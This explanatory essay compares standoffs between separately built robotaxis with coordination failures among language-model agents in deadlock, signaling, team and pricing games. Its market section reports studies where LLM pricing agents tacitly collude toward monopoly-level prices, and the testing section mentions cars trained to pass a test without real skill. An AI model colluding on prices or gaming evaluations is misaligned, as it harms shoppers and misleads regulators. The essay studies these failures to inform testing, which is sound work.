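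These results show that language can carry the information, but they are weaker evidence about rival companies, because the cars in such tests usually run software from one research team. In *CoopReflect* (2025), for example, simulated cars learned what to say to each other, and the researchers then condensed the learned strategies into one small model. Cars trained together could develop private meanings for ordinary words, just as jointly trained policies develop private habits, so these systems would need cross-play tests with models from separate teams.

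In the ambulance experiment with American and Indian driving rules, if one model had announced that it was moving right, the other could have adapted. But if both announce their plans at the same moment and both then change them, the conflict remains. Putting a claim of urgency into words also doesn't make it more likely to be true.

### Testing rival cars together

US rules for robotaxis mostly treat each company separately. NHTSA collects crash reports, and California collects reports of stalled cars and limits how long companies can take to answer calls from emergency crews. None of these rules requires a company to show that its cars can get past a rival's on a narrow street. Companies may test this privately, but Waymo, Tesla and Zoox do not appear to have published any such tests.

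Standards bodies have addressed the problem more directly but haven't settled it. ETSI notes that its proposal and SAE's describe road space differently, and that the two organizations are trying to harmonize them. It also suggests that the industry may have to agree on how to handle particular situations one by one. A shared message format would let engineers test whether two cars interpret each other's messages correctly, but not whether the cars decide sensibly who yields.

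A regulator could test that directly, in simulation first and then on a closed road. Testing every pair of companies would be impractical, since ten companies make 45 pairs and each software update could change the results. Testing each company's cars against a standard set of partners would be simpler. The set could include a car that never backs up, one that always does, one that follows the closer-car rule and one that waits for the other car to act. The test should also pair the company's car with a copy of itself and put a second car behind one of them. The regulator would need to keep some partners secret, or companies could train their cars to pass the test without training them to handle other cars.

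## What carries over to other separately built AI agents

Regulators could use the same kind of test for AI agents that don't drive, such as programs that set prices for competing shops or edit the same files. This would be worth doing if standoffs between vehicles happen mainly because the vehicles were designed separately, but much less so if they happen mainly because streets are narrow and cars are heavy.

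### The road cases side by side

| Case | Shared design? | What they could observe or say | Cost of the conflict | What ended it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos and Skynet, 2007 | No | Each other's position and movement | Minor scrapes | The collision itself | Strong: logs from both teams |
| Cruise-control convoys | Some identical, some mixed | Gap and speed of the car ahead | Lost traffic flow, some emergency braking | Longer gaps, or a driver stepping in | Strong, but from older cars |
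| "Waymo Chicken" clip | Yes | Each other's movement | Perhaps 10 minutes | Unknown | Weak: one short video |
| San Francisco power outage, 2025 | Yes | Dark signals; questions to staff | Blocked streets, a late ambulance | Answers from staff, or retrieval | Fairly strong: company and city records |
| Three-company standoff in Austin, 2026 | No | Movement, as far as outsiders know | A blocked street | Unknown | Weak: one video |
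| Tartu intersection tests | Yes | Exact positions and speeds | No collisions in 63 trials | A habit learned in training | Good, but only in simulation |
| NOMAD policies | Same method, separate runs | Nearby traffic | Almost none | Probably humanlike habits | Moderate: few close contests |
| Racing drones | One team, several training methods | Other drones' movement, for most policies | A crash | Training against varied opponents | Good in simulation; nine real races |
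| Fleets choosing routes | Yes, within a fleet | Other cars' routes | Longer trips for human drivers | No impasse to end | Theory and simulation |

The evidence is weakest for the most important cases, where robotaxis compete for space on public streets. The public has little more than a video of the incident in the clip, and the same is true of the Austin standoff. Researchers know far more about cases where someone kept logs or could rerun the scene.

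Several of these agents did well with familiar partners but badly with unfamiliar ones. Drones that had trained together almost never touched, but crashed when each raced against copies of itself. The Tartu cars got through all 63 conflicts with copies of themselves, but deadlocked with another simulator's cars. Testing an agent alone, or only with the partners it trained with, doesn't show how it behaves with unfamiliar agents. That behavior may be fine, as it was for the NOMAD policies, but their developers learned this only by combining policies from different training runs.

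### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Economists and philosophers used encounters on the road as examples for decades before AI researchers did. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues used self-driving vehicles as their near-term example, alongside pandemic preparedness. They asked whether a car would understand a police officer waving it through an intersection, and whether it could communicate well enough with "another brand of driver AI" to travel in a close convoy.

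*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al.), which also contains the experiment with American and Indian driving rules, sorts failures by what the agents want and whether their cooperation is desirable. Miscoordination is a failure between agents with the same goal. Conflict is a failure between agents whose goals partly differ, and includes any outcome that could be better for one agent without being worse for another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, such as sellers keeping prices high together.

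Most of the standoffs are cases of miscoordination. Talos and Skynet had nothing to gain from colliding, and the cars in the "Waymo Chicken" clip and the Austin standoff would have been better off with any workable order. The cars' interests differ slightly, but Hammond and colleagues treat two vehicles on one road as having nearly the same goal, since both would lose far more in a collision than either could gain by getting slightly ahead.

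Assertive driving is a form of conflict. In the hawk-dove example, every driver ended up slightly worse off than if all had yielded. Cruise control set to a short gap is a milder case, because a setting that suits one car's passengers can slow the cars behind. A fleet that coordinates its routes in ways that leave other drivers worse off is a form of collusion.

During the power outage, the cars all sent the same request to the same staff at once. They weren't in conflict over space or following a joint plan, so the outage doesn't fit any of the three categories. Hammond and colleagues list correlated failures among similar systems separately, under the factors that can lead to trouble regardless of the agents' goals.

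Hammond and colleagues also expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another, but they think greater skill could make conflict and collusion worse. Tests of language-model agents, programs in which a language model chooses the actions, give some reason to doubt that these improvements will reduce miscoordination.

### Language models with copies and with strangers

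In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) seated five copies of one model around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbors. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five take the fork on their left at once, each holds one fork and none can eat. Copies of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Agents that acted at random deadlocked in only 13%, probably because they seldom all did the same thing.

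In 20 runs, Gemini no longer deadlocked when an extra paragraph of instructions told even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. The Oberlin telephone rule worked the same way.

The one-shot games in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) fit the same pattern. Copies of a model often did well when they had to choose the same action, but open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worse than the game-theoretic baseline when they had to choose different ones.

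Two identical cars can mirror each other exactly, but copies of a language model pick their words partly at random and may receive different information, so they can also misunderstand each other as strangers do. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave each of two agents half the map of a maze and let them agree on a route in conversation. Two copies of Grok-3 misunderstood each other because one gave positions as row and column and the other read them as column and row.

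Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, make the link to driving directly. One of their games puts two agents at opposite ends of a tunnel that has room for only one in the middle, modeled on a video of two Waymos each trying to yield to the other. They looked most closely at a simpler game. Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 points to remove the wall, which leaves the pair with a sure 5. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability q, signaling is better only when

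10q − 10(1 − q) > 5, so q > 0.75.

Strangers can't know whether the light means cat or dog, so the chance that they agree on its meaning, q, is about 0.5, and signaling earns nothing on average. Gemini 3 Pro used the light to mean cat anyway. In one game its partner, GPT-5.2, took it to mean dog, reasoning that this was the natural convention.

GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. It now turned on the light regardless of which animal was there, so the light gave Bob no information.

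Newer models weren't reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2. If this holds in other settings, miscoordination won't fade just because models improve.

Given a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the models consistently removed the wall. The instruction made failures less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But in games where agents could have worked out a convention as they played, the instruction pushed them toward the safe option, like a car that always stops. Developers would also have to agree to use it.

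### Mixed teams

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of three agents in a survival game where some tasks need two or three of them to act together. They compared each of six mixed teams with the average score its three models had achieved when playing with copies of themselves. All six mixed teams coordinated worse, by an average of 3.3 percentage points against baselines of about 7 to 12%, but five of them did better on the game's other tasks.

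Separate developers may not be the cause of this drop, although it looks like good evidence that unfamiliar agents coordinate badly. The three teams that mixed developers lost 2.7 points on average, while the three made up entirely of Google models lost 3.8. On tasks that need every member, a team may also be little better than its weakest member, and would then fall below the average even if its members' habits didn't conflict.

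In the maze experiments, mixed pairs generally did no better than the stronger model did with its own copy. A weak partner could explain that, but not why Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each did better with a copy of itself than with the other. It also mattered who spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1-mini covered about 77% of the route when o3 opened the conversation and 62% when GPT-4.1-mini did, partly because o3 tended to adopt the weaker model's way of describing the maze.

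Mixing different models in a team doesn't always hurt performance. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) added one Grok 3 Mini to Hanabi teams otherwise made up of o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the all-Grok 3 Mini and all-o4-mini teams. They tested only that pairing, and the choice of partner can affect results a great deal. In the bomb-defusing game of *GPTNT* (2026), success ranged from 6.4% to 40.9% depending on which models filled the two roles.

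### A mixed market

In a market, coordination can be the failure. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four language-model sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, with reasoning set as low as possible, and ran each mixture of models 20 times. A score of 0 means profits were at the competitive level, and a score of 1 means they were at the monopoly level.

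| Sellers | Score of the mixed market | Average for the same models in uniform markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and uniform ones 0.40, a gap that chance could easily produce. The market with all four models scored much lower than its baseline, but that result isn't statistically secure after correcting for the number of comparisons. A low score also doesn't always mean that shoppers benefit. GPT sellers on their own scored −0.15 because their prices rose above the monopoly level and drove customers away.

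The three mixtures with Gemini and one other model all scored above their baselines, though not by enough to rule out chance. Gemini always opened with a high price, and its rivals tended to settle a few cents below it. Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. The differences between the sellers gave them roles, much as arrival order does for cars at an intersection. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that differences between agents weakened collusion, except that a gap in model size could strengthen it, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following. A regulator therefore can't assume that shops will compete just because they bought their software from different developers.

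### Where roads and software differ

Drivers share a legal code, even if it doesn't cover every case, such as a flat, narrow street. A car's movement partly shows what it will do next, and stopping is often safe. Companies must report certain crashes, and someone can come and drive a stuck car away. Two software agents with different owners may have none of these safeguards. An agent may not see another's edit to a shared file until that edit has overwritten its own work. Stopping may not be safe either, because a selling agent that stops responding leaves its last price on display. There appears to be no general duty to report such incidents.

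Software agents have some advantages over vehicles. Unlike a crash, overwriting a file can often be undone. A shared computer system also usually has an owner who can make agents take turns. When Hasan and BusiReddyGari had their agents act one at a time, Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped deadlocking, but copies of Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in 60% of runs, largely because they kept waiting.

Software agents can also talk more easily than cars, but how they talk matters. In the fork game, one round of messages before each move hardly helped Gemini, but three rounds ended the deadlocks. A single round gives the agents no chance to check their revised plans. In the survival game, Tessera and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3% when the agents couldn't send messages.

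Messages can also help models from different developers. In driving simulations, *LangCoop* paired a car run by GPT-4o-mini with one run by Gemini 2.0 or Llama 3.2, and both pairs drove better when they could communicate. But the cars used a common message system built by one team. Davidson and colleagues argue that nobody can design a protocol for every situation in advance, or force other people's agents to follow it. In a market, easier communication could also help sellers fix prices.

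### How far the lessons go

The problem in the example of policies P and Q also appears in games without cars, sensors or traffic law, which is a reason to think its lessons apply broadly. When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write complete programs for playing such games, the programs did well with copies of themselves but worse with independently written ones, even when the same model had written both.

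Failure rates are less likely to carry over. In the fork game, going from five agents to ten cut Gemini's deadlock rate from 90% to 10%, and one paragraph of instructions had a similar effect. If rates change that much within a single game, the share of robotaxi meetings that end in a jam is probably a poor guide to how often two coding agents block each other.

Language models may also have more in common than rival driving systems do, because they are trained on much of the same human writing. That shared writing can give them focal points of the kind Schelling described. In one of the games, independently written programs nearly always matched A with 1 and C with 2, which earned them more than methods that ignore the labels. But in another, some models chose the lever with the slightly higher payoff while others chose the one marked with a big red arrow. Even alphabetical order depends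 on the language, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" comes before "Katze" in German.

The test methods should carry over better than the numbers. Whether their agents drive or set prices, developers can pair them with other companies' agents, swap the roles and concentrate on near-ties. The survival game would be a good place to start, because Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B scored almost the same on coordination at its hardest setting when each was teamed with copies of itself (8.8% and 8.7%). If teams that mixed the two still fell short, a weak teammate could no longer explain the shortfall.
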